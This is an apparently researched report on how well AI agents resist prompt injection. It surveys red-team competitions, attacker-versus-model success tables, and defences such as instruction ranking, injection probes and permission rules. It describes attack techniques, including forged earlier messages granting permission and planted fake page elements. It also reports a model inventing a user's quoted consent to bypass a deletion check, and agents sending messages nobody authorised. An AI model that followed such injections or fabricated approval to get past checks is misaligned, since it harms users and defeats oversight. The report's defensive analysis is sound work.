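The largest public test so far is a competition Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. According to Dziemian and colleagues, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models across 41 scenarios. The scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code, or operate a computer through its screen.

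Attackers subverted every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

More capable models weren't reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success with scores on a difficult science test and found only a weak relationship, which could have been chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The developer's training methods seem to matter more than general ability.

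The researchers then replayed a selection of 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the others, but none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A fixed list of attacks collected from weak models will therefore make a strong model look safer than it is. Many attacks also failed when replayed against the same model they had beaten, so a single run is weak evidence of whether an attack works.

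Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability within a single turn. Their attackers could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages real attackers usually lack, so the same people would probably succeed less often in real conditions. But the average includes beginners and half-formed attempts, and a few skilled participants contributed a disproportionate share of the successes. A company facing an expert could do worse than the average.

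Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times and uses the results to build a benchmark. It selects attacks that worked on many models and runs them against newer ones. People adapted these attacks to the models they were originally targeting, but the list is fixed before a newer model is tested. *AutoPI* reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use the benchmark in their publications.

The September 2026 version had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Fable 5.1 did best, with attackers having a 0.1% chance of success in one attempt and a 1.0% chance in 15. Opus 5 came next, at 0.4% and 4.8%. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, was at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the other developers' models were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 has since been superseded by a model Anthropic released in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*,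 2026).

The gap between developers is wide enough to matter to a company choosing a model, though the comparison isn't perfectly even. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their protections against injection, but with Anthropic's general misuse filters on. It tested rival models through their public services, which may have had extra protections. Anthropic also left out models that participants had attacked in the recent competitions, because the attacks on the list were partly tailored to those models.

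Small differences between rates are less reliable. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 put the model's attack success rate after 15 attempts at 2.0%, but by September it was 4.8%. In the meantime, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and hundreds of attacks, and the misuse filters could now pass some requests to an older model. Anyone who compared one model's July figure with another's September figure would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

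### A stronger attacker on the same tasks

Anthropic's September system card has an unusually well-controlled comparison of two attackers, using the same models, the same 40 coding scenarios and the same limit of 200 attempts. Gray Swan had trained the original Shade attacker on these scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the new ones. It later built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives results with thinking mode on, in which the model reasons in writing before it acts, and without injection probes, detectors that check tool outputs before the model acts on them.

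| Model | Original attacker: attempts | Scenarios broken | Stronger attacker: attempts | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

The ranking changed as well as the rates, and only Sonnet 5 kept its place. Opus 5 looked much safer than Fable 5.1 against the original attacker but much less safe against the stronger one. A buyer who chose between them on the first result would have picked the model more vulnerable to the stronger attacker.

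The Fable 5.1 figures also need caution because Anthropic's cybersecurity filter passed many of its requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through that model. Opus 5's rate against the original attacker had been only 0.56% in July, probably because the test did not yet include these substitutions. Sonnet 5, which had no substitutions, stayed at about 0.3%.

Anthropic argues that the stronger attacker was tested under a "highly permissive threat model" and that its success rates shouldn't be expected in the real world. The attacker practised on the same scenarios used in the test and could try 200 times. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Anthropic still considers the test useful and plans to use it as its main coding benchmark.

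This reply is fair for the absolute figures, which don't show that nine out of ten attacks on a company's coding agent will succeed. It is weaker for widely sold products, because an attacker can buy the same coding agent and practise on it without alerting anyone. The attacker can't easily copy the victim's own files, tools and instructions, so the reply is stronger for a company with an unusual setup than for one that uses the defaults.

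Most of Opus 5's apparent protection disappeared when the attacks got better, even though the model itself hadn't changed. Regardless of how realistic the attacker is, the result shows how much less protection hardening can provide as attackers improve.

Tests on finished products would help settle how much the attacker's advantages matter. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has organised a three-week public contest with large prizes to attack the complete agents that companies sell, including their harnesses.

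### Code and computer screens

The same model can be much easier to subvert in one setting than in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. When it operated a computer by viewing screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one breach in 200 attempts was 78.6%. Both results are for the model without extra safeguards.

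By September, Anthropic's newer models had improved greatly at computer use. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, again without probes:

| Model, with thinking on | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Opus 5 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 |
| Fable 5 | 2.50% | 6 of 14 |

Sonnet 5, the strongest of these models in the coding tests, was far behind Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 here. The difference between the top two is meaningless, because it comes from five successes against two in 2,800 attempts.

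In the Gray Swan benchmark, which used a different set of attacks, computer use was Fable 5.1's weakest area. Attackers succeeded there 4.1% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and not at all in tool use. The two tests give conflicting results about which setting is more dangerous for the same model, so it would be wrong to conclude that computer use has become the safer one. A company can't safely assume that a result from one setting applies to another, and even within a setting it should look for more than one test.

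The success rate of attacks also depends on the model's settings. In computer-use tests, 0.18% of attempts to subvert Opus 5 succeeded with thinking on, compared with 3.57% with it off. Anthropic had reported 0.39% with thinking off in July, but Gray Swan later discovered that thinking had been on by default in those runs. A company that had turned thinking off to save money would have relied on a rate that was too low.

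### What to ask about a reported rate

Suppose a vendor tells the accounts company that its agent has an attack success rate of 0.5%. The company should ask for:

1. The number of successes, attempts and scenarios. A result of zero doesn't mean that the risk is zero. Even if 200 independent attempts all fail, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% level of confidence.
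2. The measured chance of at least one success after as many attempts as an attacker could plausibly make. For an agent that reads public e-mail, that may be hundreds.
3. A description of the attacker, including whether it could revise its attacks against this defence and whether people took part as well as software.
4. The exact configuration, including the model version, its thinking setting, the safeguards in use and any older model that may answer in its place. The company should then check that it is buying the same configuration.
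5. Results for tasks like its own. A vendor that tested only precise requests hasn't tested "deal with the new mail".
6. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completes with the defence on, and the attack success rate with it off.

Many vendors can't supply all this. A mid-2026 VentureBeat comparison found that Anthropic published injection results for four settings, while OpenAI published only one score, which covered known attacks in one setting. VentureBeat found no injection results for Google's Gemini 3 models.

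Where the answers are missing, the company can still work with a range of success rates. If the accounts assistant receives 100 hostile e-mails a year and each false payment costs $50,000, a success rate of one in 1,000 means an expected loss of $5,000 a year, and a rate of one in two means $2.5 million. If a $3,000 check on outgoing payments is worth buying even at the low end, the company doesn't need to wait for a better estimate.

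## Making the model harder to subvert

A company that rents a model can add its own check on payments, but it depends mostly on the developer to make the model harder to manipulate. Developers have three main methods: training the model to rank instructions by source, training it against new attacks that an automated attacker keeps generating, and running injection probes on whatever its tools return. The two training methods need no extra software while the agent works, but a probe has to run every time the agent reads something.

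### Ranking instructions by source

A model receives text from several sources. OpenAI trains its models to rank these sources, with system messages such as safety policies at the top, then the product's developer, then the user, and finally anything a tool returns. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only when it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one. A hostile e-mail reaches the accounts assistant through its mail tool, so the e-mail's instructions rank last.

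OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) explains how the company teaches this with a set of exercises called IH-Challenge. The company uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Each exercise is a short conversation in which a high-ranking message sets a simple rule, such as answering only "Yes" or "No", and a lower-ranking message is designed to make the model break it. A short program then checks whether the reply followed the rule.

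OpenAI kept the rules simple so that a failure would show that the model had ranked instructions badly, rather than that it had struggled with a hard one. It scored replies with a program because a language model acting as judge can make mistakes. To stop the model from earning high scores by refusing everything, OpenAI designed the exercises so that no single trick works on all of them.

The table compares GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, before and after this training. Higher is better in every row.

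| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Following the system message over the user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Following the developer over the user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Following the system message over the developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Avoiding needless refusals (IH-Challenge) | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Avoiding needless refusals (TensorTrust) | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Difficult science questions | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Chat comparisons won against o1, an older model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
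| Preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

OpenAI put the last five rows under the heading "No capability regressions". The heading fits the science score, but the last two rows suggest the training made ordinary answers slightly less appealing.

The trained model also resisted prompt injection better on two benchmarks, even though its training exercises were much simpler than an agent's work. OpenAI describes its own benchmark as static, so the improvement there may not hold against an attacker who adapts.

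Ranking resolves conflicts between instructions, so it helps less when there is no conflict. If the clerk tells the assistant to deal with the new mail, an e-mail asking for a payment doesn't contradict the clerk. An attacker can also plant false data instead of an instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) demonstrates this on Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. The user asked for a summary of a page's customer reviews, one of which contained text that the agent mistook for a "Read More" button. The agent tried to click that button as part of the user's task, but it clicked the page's real "Buy Now" button instead.

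### Training against an attacker that keeps improving

A model can also learn from attacks that work on it. OpenAI does this for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, using a second language model as the attacker:

1. The attacker proposes some text to plant where the agent will read it.
2. A simulator works out how the agent would respond, and returns the agent's reasoning and actions to the attacker.
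3. The attacker revises the text and tries again, several times, before settling on a final attack. Reinforcement learning makes it better at this over many rounds.
4. OpenAI retrains the agent, concentrating on the attacks that currently beat it, and the attacker starts again on the new version.

OpenAI's attacker can see the agent's full reasoning, which the company hides from outsiders. OpenAI hopes this advantage will let it find attacks before criminals do. The attacker has steered the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and has come up with strategies that OpenAI's human testers had not.

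The developer has to supply the computing power to train the attacker, run the simulations and retrain the agent, and it has to repeat this work because attackers keep improving. Opus 5's results in the previous section show how quickly a model's apparent resistance can disappear when attackers improve.

There is less public evidence on how much each round of retraining helps. OpenAI released a retrained agent to all Atlas users in December 2025. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, the updated agent detected the company's demonstration attack and warned the user, but a spokesperson declined to say whether successful injections had measurably fallen.

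Anthropic trains Claude in a similar way, planting injections in simulated web pages and rewarding the model for recognising and refusing them. In its browser tests, an adaptive attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, compared with 13.8% for the earlier Sonnet 4.5. The two models differ in other ways, so we can't credit the whole improvement to this training.

Training can have side effects too. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, compared Meta's Llama 3.3 with SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist injections. Each model ran an e-mail assistant that could send messages. When the user had asked only for a summary, the assistant should not have sent anything, but Llama sent a message about half the time and SecAlign did so 85% to 88% of the time.

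SecAlign was also worse than Llama at warning about injections. The researchers gave both models 4,300 e-mails containing injections written by people, and asked for a summary with a warning about anything suspicious. Neither model obeyed the injections, but Llama flagged 89.8% of them and SecAlign only 54.6%. A company that relied on those warnings to detect attacks would have been worse off with the hardened model.

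Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that training taught SecAlign to ignore text that looks like an attack without teaching it what the user had authorised. SecAlign is a single research model built on an older open model, so commercial models may not have the same problem. A developer can check by testing for unauthorised actions and missed warnings as well as successful attacks.

### Checking what tools return

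Injection probes check tool outputs while the agent works, and Anthropic runs them in many of its products. In its Chrome extension, the detectors look for commands in hidden text, altered images and deceptive page elements. When they find one, the software changes how Claude behaves.

Detectors vary a lot in quality. In the Opus 4.5 browser tests, Anthropic's original safeguards lowered the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. A buyer therefore learns very little about a product's security from the fact that it has an injection filter.

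In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported results with and without probes for the 40 coding scenarios described earlier. These are the figures for the stronger attacker, with thinking on and 200 attempts per scenario:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded: no probes | With probes | Scenarios broken: no probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
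| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

For Fable 5.1, probes prevented more than three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Probes would therefore cut the expected loss from repeated false payments by more than three-quarters, but they would do little to stop someone who can try 200 times from stealing the customer file once.

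Probes help more against an attacker who gets only a few tries. By the rough formula in the previous section, an attacker who makes five attempts would succeed at least once about 50% of the time with probes and 98% of the time without them. A company therefore gets more from a probe if someone reviews its warnings and blocks senders who keep trying.

The benefit also varied between models. Probes prevented only about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Sonnet 5, which was the hardest of the four models to subvert without probes. Perhaps the attacks that succeed against a resistant model also look least like attacks. If so, a company can't assume that a probe which stops 80% of attacks on one model will stop as many on another.

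Against the original, weaker attacker, probes cut the attack success rate on Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 2.05% and the number of broken scenarios from 31 to 18. Probes made no difference for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5 in the computer-use tests, where attacks on both models rarely succeeded even without them.

Probes also have to process everything the agent reads, so the computing bill grows with the agent's workload. False alarms can cost more. Suppose the accounts assistant reads 50,000 e-mails a year, of which 100 are hostile. A probe that catches 80 of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 499 false alarms, or about six for every attack it catches. Someone has to check the flagged messages, or some suppliers won't get paid. The numbers are invented, but hostile messages are usually a small minority, so most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. A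 buyer should ask for the false-alarm rate along with the attack success rate.

### When an older model answers

Anthropic runs classifiers to prevent people from misusing its models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. One of these is the cybersecurity filter that passed many of Fable 5.1's requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic wants a wide safety margin, so it accepts that the classifiers will block some harmless work.

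This substitution, called a fallback, explains most of Fable 5.1's poor results in coding. In the test with the stronger attacker and no probes, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were among those requests. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests itself.

It would be wrong to conclude that Fable 5.1 can't be subverted. The classifier chose which requests it saw, and may have diverted the most dangerous attacks to the older model. In Anthropic's browser test, with safeguards off, Fable 5.1 did fall for some attacks directly:

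| Model that handled the attempt | Approximate share of attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 84% | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 11% | 20 |
| Opus 5 | 5% | 1 |

In 1,100 attempts, attacks succeeded about one time in six when Opus 4.8 took over and less than one time in 100 when Fable 5.1 handled the task alone.

Falling back to an older model doesn't always make attacks more likely to succeed. In the Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 4.8 or another older model handled 23% of the attempts on Fable 5.1, and attacks succeeded about as often with the fallback as without it. Fallbacks don't explain every failure either, since the stronger coding attacker also beat Opus 5 and Fable 5 directly.

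Still, a deployment can be only as resistant as the weakest model that may answer. An attacker who knew about the fallback might add text about hacking to an injection to trigger a switch to the older model. A company should ask its vendor which models can answer, what triggers a switch, and whether the task can stop instead. Stopping would lose some legitimate work, but it may be the better choice for an agent that can make payments.

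### The argument that some attacks will always work

The first section gave David C's explanation for prompt injection, which is that language models don't keep instructions separate from data. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on healthcare agents, likewise calls it a structural feature rather than a fixable bug. These explanations leave open whether a different kind of model could solve the problem. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument would apply even to a model that separated instructions from data perfectly.

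One approach applies contextual integrity, a theory of privacy, to an agent's actions. The theory judges whether sharing information is appropriate by looking at who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what it contains and on what terms it is shared. Suppose someone e-mails an agent to ask for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. Even if the request is clear, the agent needs to know whether the approval is real.

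The argument goes like this:

1. Whether an action is appropriate can depend on facts outside the message, such as whether a manager approved it.
2. An agent can check some of those facts, but for others it has only the sender's word.
3. An attacker can make the same unverifiable claims as an honest sender.
4. So there can be two situations, one honest and one hostile, in which the agent has exactly the same information.
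5. An agent with the same information must be equally likely to act in both.

If *p* is the chance that the agent acts, then *p* is its chance of carrying out the attack and 1 − *p* is its chance of blocking the honest request. Therefore

**chance of obeying the attack + chance of blocking the honest request = 1**

At least one of those chances must be 50% or more. Training can change *p*, but it can't make both errors unlikely.

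The proof doesn't depend on how language models work, so a human clerk with the same e-mail and no way to check it would face the same choice. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about filters in March 2026, when it wrote that spotting a well-developed attack amounts to detecting a lie, often without the context needed to do so.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested whether agents and filters have this trouble in practice. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business e-mails, with the two e-mails in each pair differing in a single clause. One version falsely claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, while the other said that an automated reply would be fine. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection detector, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Neither detector could see what the user had authorised, so this tested whether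 they could tell the difference from the e-mail alone.

The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write attacks against an e-mail assistant running on the same model. The user had not authorised any replies. The attacker revised each e-mail up to 15 times, in three separate runs for each of 150 scenarios. It got the assistant to send a reply in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original e-mails. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message in which the user gave permission, and quote it further down the thread. The best e-mails also worked on other companies' models, with success rates from 63.3% to 92.6%.

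### How far the argument reaches

The 96.7% figure comes from conditions that favoured the attacker. The attacker could read the assistant's instructions, which told the assistant to act on its own judgement and not to ask the user before sending. The assistant also could not check whether the user had written the quoted message. A real mail system could expose many of the forgeries by checking the user's sent folder.

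Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that checks like this can remove the ambiguity. Their theorem applies only where an honest request and an attack look identical to the agent after every available check, and it doesn't prove that such a pair exists in every deployment. They expect, but don't prove, that such cases will become more common as agents gain autonomy, because attackers can invent new stories and each check covers only some of them.

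The theorem is also compatible with low losses. Suppose one in 100 messages asking the accounts assistant to change a supplier's bank details is forged, and the assistant can't tell which. Obeying a forgery costs $50,000 and blocking an honest request costs $100. Always obeying would cost an average of $500 per message, always blocking would cost $99, and choosing at random would cost something in between. Training can't remove this trade-off, but more information can. If a $10 phone call to the supplier reliably shows whether a request is genuine, calling every time is cheaper than any of these options.

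Some apparent judgement problems have an even easier remedy, a standing instruction that takes almost no effort to write. In another of the researchers' tests, a colleague's e-mail asked the assistant to do a permitted task and also to send an outside message, which it was not allowed to do. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. The test involved no attacker, however, and a manipulated model may ignore such an instruction.

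It is also unclear how much attackers currently gain from subtlety. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, blunt orders to override the rules, attacks hidden in legitimate-looking content, and attempts to impersonate the user or someone in authority each succeeded 3.4% of the time. These averages include many unskilled attempts, so a persistent expert might do better with a convincing story. But they do mean developers can't stop training models against crude attacks yet.

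### Has anyone solved browser injection?

Some measured gains look large enough to challenge pessimism about prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. It noted that OpenAI had recently said the problem might never go away.

In September, Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 110 browser scenarios and again recorded no successes against Opus 5. It also recorded none against Sonnet 5 or Fable 5.1. The one success against the older Fable 5 came through a fallback to Opus 4.8.

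But both zeros depended on auto mode, which combines probes with a classifier that can block the agent's actions. Without those protections, the figures for Opus 5 were 3.7% in July and 2.09% in September. So we can't credit the zeros to the model, or even to hardening alone. The September test also reused attacks that Anthropic had developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. An attacker working directly against the complete product might do better. The coding results are a reason for caution, since the stronger attacker broke every scenario for Opus 5 even with probes on.

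The browser results show that a well-protected product can resist a demanding set of known attacks. That is an improvement on 2025, and it should reduce losses to attackers who copy existing methods. It doesn't contradict Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, whose argument is about messages that nobody could identify as hostile, however carefully they read them.

OpenAI sees a role for both hardening models and restricting what they can do. In December 2025 it compared prompt injection to online scams and wrote that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but expected faster retraining to make attacks harder and more expensive. In March 2026 it reported that most of the attacks it knew of on ChatGPT failed because the model's safety training led it to refuse, but it still advised designers to limit the damage from those that succeed. It also expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation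 better than a person would, though it says using one won't always be feasible or worth the cost.

### One fix for every deployment

When a developer improves a model, everyone who uses the new version benefits. OpenAI's December update reached every Atlas user, and none of them had to trace data flows or rewrite permissions to get it. A small company with no security staff gets the same protection from the update as a bank does.

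A weakness in a model also spreads to every agent built on it. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one e-mail to a thousand inboxes and subvert every agent that falls for it. Companies that share a model may therefore suffer losses at the same time, even if each one's expected loss is low.

Hardening also doesn't remove any of the agent's permissions. The accounts assistant can still read the customer file, write to any supplier and pay any invoice. This makes hardening attractive where an agent needs broad access to be useful, as long as false alarms and needless refusals stay rare. But an attack that gets through can do as much damage as before.

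As in the gym-booking case, an agent can also overstep without any hostile content. Fable 5.1 had Anthropic's best result on the Gray Swan injection benchmark, yet the company's internal monitoring caught it inventing a user's consent. The model tried to delete a job to free up computing capacity, which required the user's explicit approval. It got past the check by quoting the user as writing "Bypass limit for deletes please", which the user never wrote. An injection probe would have had nothing to detect, because nobody had planted an instruction. Anthropic found such attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

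## Cutting permissions, tools and network access

Fable 5.1's invented quotation would have made no difference if its login had been unable to delete jobs. A company can set limits like that without retraining a model or waiting for a better one. It reviews everything the agent can access, removes access the work doesn't need and narrows the rest.

### Six cuts, in order

The table shows six cuts to the accounts assistant, assuming it also came with a web browser it rarely needs. The dollar limits are invented.

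| Cut | What changes | Harm it removes | Work it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove unused tools | The web browser goes | Data leaking through web addresses the assistant opens | An occasional look at a supplier's website |
| 2. Separate reading from writing | The assistant can read supplier records but not edit them | An attacker's account number replacing a supplier's | Updating a supplier's details |
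| 3. Issue a short-lived login for each task | The morning's login opens only the supplier accounts and expires at noon | A leak of the customer file, and later use of a stolen login | Answering a question about a customer, or working overnight |
| 4. Limit outgoing connections | Mail goes only to suppliers' addresses on file | Data going straight to an attacker | Replying to a new supplier |
| 5. Isolate the machine | The assistant runs in a sealed-off environment, away from the company's other files and computers | Damage spreading to other systems | Using a file from a shared drive |
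| 6. Cap amounts and rates | The payment system refuses more than $5,000 per payment or $20,000 a day | Large or rapidly repeated false payments | Paying a large invoice without the clerk |

Removing unneeded tools first saves effort, because nobody has to write connection rules or spending caps for a tool that is no longer there. Removing a tool also tends to take less work than restricting it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a rule that denies a tool by name removes it altogether, according to Anthropic's documentation.

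For logins, OpenAI recommends exchanging a record of the task for a credential that covers one resource and one kind of action. The credential should stay out of the model's input. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) shows why by accident. While testing coding agents, Dhuri left access keys for four AI companies in the test environment, and one agent listed its settings and printed all four. Expiry dates also matter in an emergency, because stopping an agent doesn't cancel a login it has already passed to another service. But short-lived access works poorly for recurring jobs, such as the Frontier Model Forum's example of an agent that updates a calendar from the inbox every day.

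Outgoing connections need to be limited on the network itself as well as in each tool. OpenAI warns that an agent with a shell, which lets it run any command, can get around other controls if its machine can connect anywhere. Some developers also stop agents from automatically opening web addresses that aren't already in a public index. An address that an attacker has just made up to carry stolen data wouldn't be in that index.

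Buyers can't assume that a coding agent comes isolated. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that the popular OpenCode has no operating-system-level isolation. By default it allows everything inside the project folder and asks before touching files elsewhere or reading files that usually hold passwords.

With only the $5,000 limit per payment, an attacker who succeeds ten times still gets $50,000. The daily limit stops that from happening in one day, but five days of unnoticed fraud could cost $100,000. Caps mainly give people time to notice fraud, so they are more useful if someone reviews the payments every day.

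### Rules that look inside the request

The accounts assistant has to keep its payment tool, so a list of permitted tools can't stop a false payment. A useful rule also has to check the details of each request, such as the payee and the amount.

In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) measured how much this precision matters. They gave two small open models 13 simulated tasks and 12 tools, and planted instructions in what the agents read. The table shows results for the larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, with 156 attacks on each defence.

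| Defence | Agent attempted the attack | Attack took effect | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 86% | 99% |
| List of permitted tools | 88% | 67% | 99% |
| Careful checks on recipients, files and other details | 81% | 22% | 95% |
| Rules limited to what the user's task needs | 84% | 8% | 99% |
| No rules, but outside text marked and screened by a detector | 0% | 0% | 100% |

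The agent was about as easy to fool with the rules as without them. Under the tightest rules, it attempted the attack 84% of the time, but few attempts had any effect. All the attacks that still succeeded came from one task, in which the user wanted a report on pressure readings and the attacker got the agent to write a false one. The agent had to be able to write the report, so no rule about recipients or files could have helped.

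The detector in the last row stopped every attack, which favours hardening, but the attacks came from a fixed list, and Nasr and colleagues showed that attackers who adapt can get past detectors. With the smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the detector let 10% of attacks take effect, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 50% to 37%. The tightest rules let 1% of attacks through on that model and raised completion to 71%. Without rules, the smaller model had taken unauthorised actions in 40% of the runs that contained no attack, and blocking those actions kept it on task.

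Careless rules can still let a determined attacker through. Aljumaily and colleagues wrote 33 variants of their attacks that hid a forbidden action, for example by adding the attacker to a list of legitimate recipients. The list of permitted tools would have let through 27 of these variants, simple checks on details 18, careful checks 6, and the task-specific rules 1.

### Progent, a checker outside the model

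Nobody can write task-specific rules by hand for every request a user might make, so *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write them and ordinary software to enforce them.

A Progent rule specifies whether it allows or forbids a call, which tool it covers, what conditions the call's arguments must meet, and what to do after a refusal. Progent checks every tool call before it runs. It applies the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and refuses any call that no rule allows. After a refusal, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or, by default, return an error that explains the problem so that the agent can try something else.

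Shi and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's e-mail "TODOs for the week" says.

1. Before the agent reads anything, the rule-writing model sees only the user's request and the list of tools. It allows one action, a search for that e-mail.
2. Alice's message asks for a summary of the user's recent mail, posted to the user's account on the chat service Slack. The model proposes rules that allow reading mail and posting to Slack. These widen the agent's access, so they need approval.
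3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model narrows the rule to allow posts to that name only, and this takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent e-mails tells the agent to forward the inbox to an attacker. The agent tries, but no rule allows it to send e-mail, so the software refuses.
5. The agent gets the error and goes on to post the summary.

The hostile e-mail might also fool the model that writes the rules, so a separate program called a solver compares each proposed set of rules with the current one. The solver can prove whether the new rules would allow any call that the current ones would not. If they would, the change waits for approval, however harmless it looks.

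On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, Progent cut the success rate against an agent running GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, from 39.9% to 1.0% with little loss of usefulness. This test automatically approved every rule change that widened access, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes widened access, so the reviewer would have had fairly little to do.

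Progent also helped models that already resisted attacks. The attack success rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 4.8% to 0.3% for a 70-billion-parameter version of SecAlign. These reductions are proportionally nearly as large as the one for GPT-4o. But Progent prevented about 39 successes per hundred attacks on GPT-4o and only about six on Claude, so a company gains less from it if its model is already hard to subvert.

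Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the access the task requires, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product. They also acknowledge that it doesn't check what the agent writes to its user.

### A second group tries to break it

The 1.0% came from a fixed test, the kind that had made many detectors look more effective than they were. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, therefore repeated the experiment with an attack aimed at Progent's weakest part, the model that writes the rules. Their injected text described the harmful action as a necessary step that the user had already authorised. They ran everything three times, with Qwen2.5-7B as both the agent and the rule writer.

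| Setting | Attack success: no defence | Progent | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack: no defence | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent held up, but the test was an easy one. Narisetty and colleagues wrote a single attack template by hand and did not refine it by trial and error. They suspect that its polite wording made the agent less likely to follow it, which would explain why the template did worse than the standard attack. They used only eight user tasks per setting, and the office tasks can't be used to judge security because no attack worked there even without a defence. Nobody knows yet how Progent would fare against the attackers that Nasr and colleagues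 used.

The drawbacks were much larger than in the original study. The agent completed 27.1% of its tasks instead of 45.2%, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to a language model. The small rule-writing model may be the reason, since Shi and colleagues had used the stronger GPT-4o. If so, a company can't judge how much a checker like this will hinder an agent without knowing which model writes its rules.

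Other designs vary as widely. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* that IsolateGPT, which isolates each application from the others, lowered task success by up to 34%. Their own system, which tracks how information moves between tools, stopped every attack in their tests and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. Because they were comparing a rival system with their own, someone else needs to repeat the comparison.

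### What agents do with the access they have

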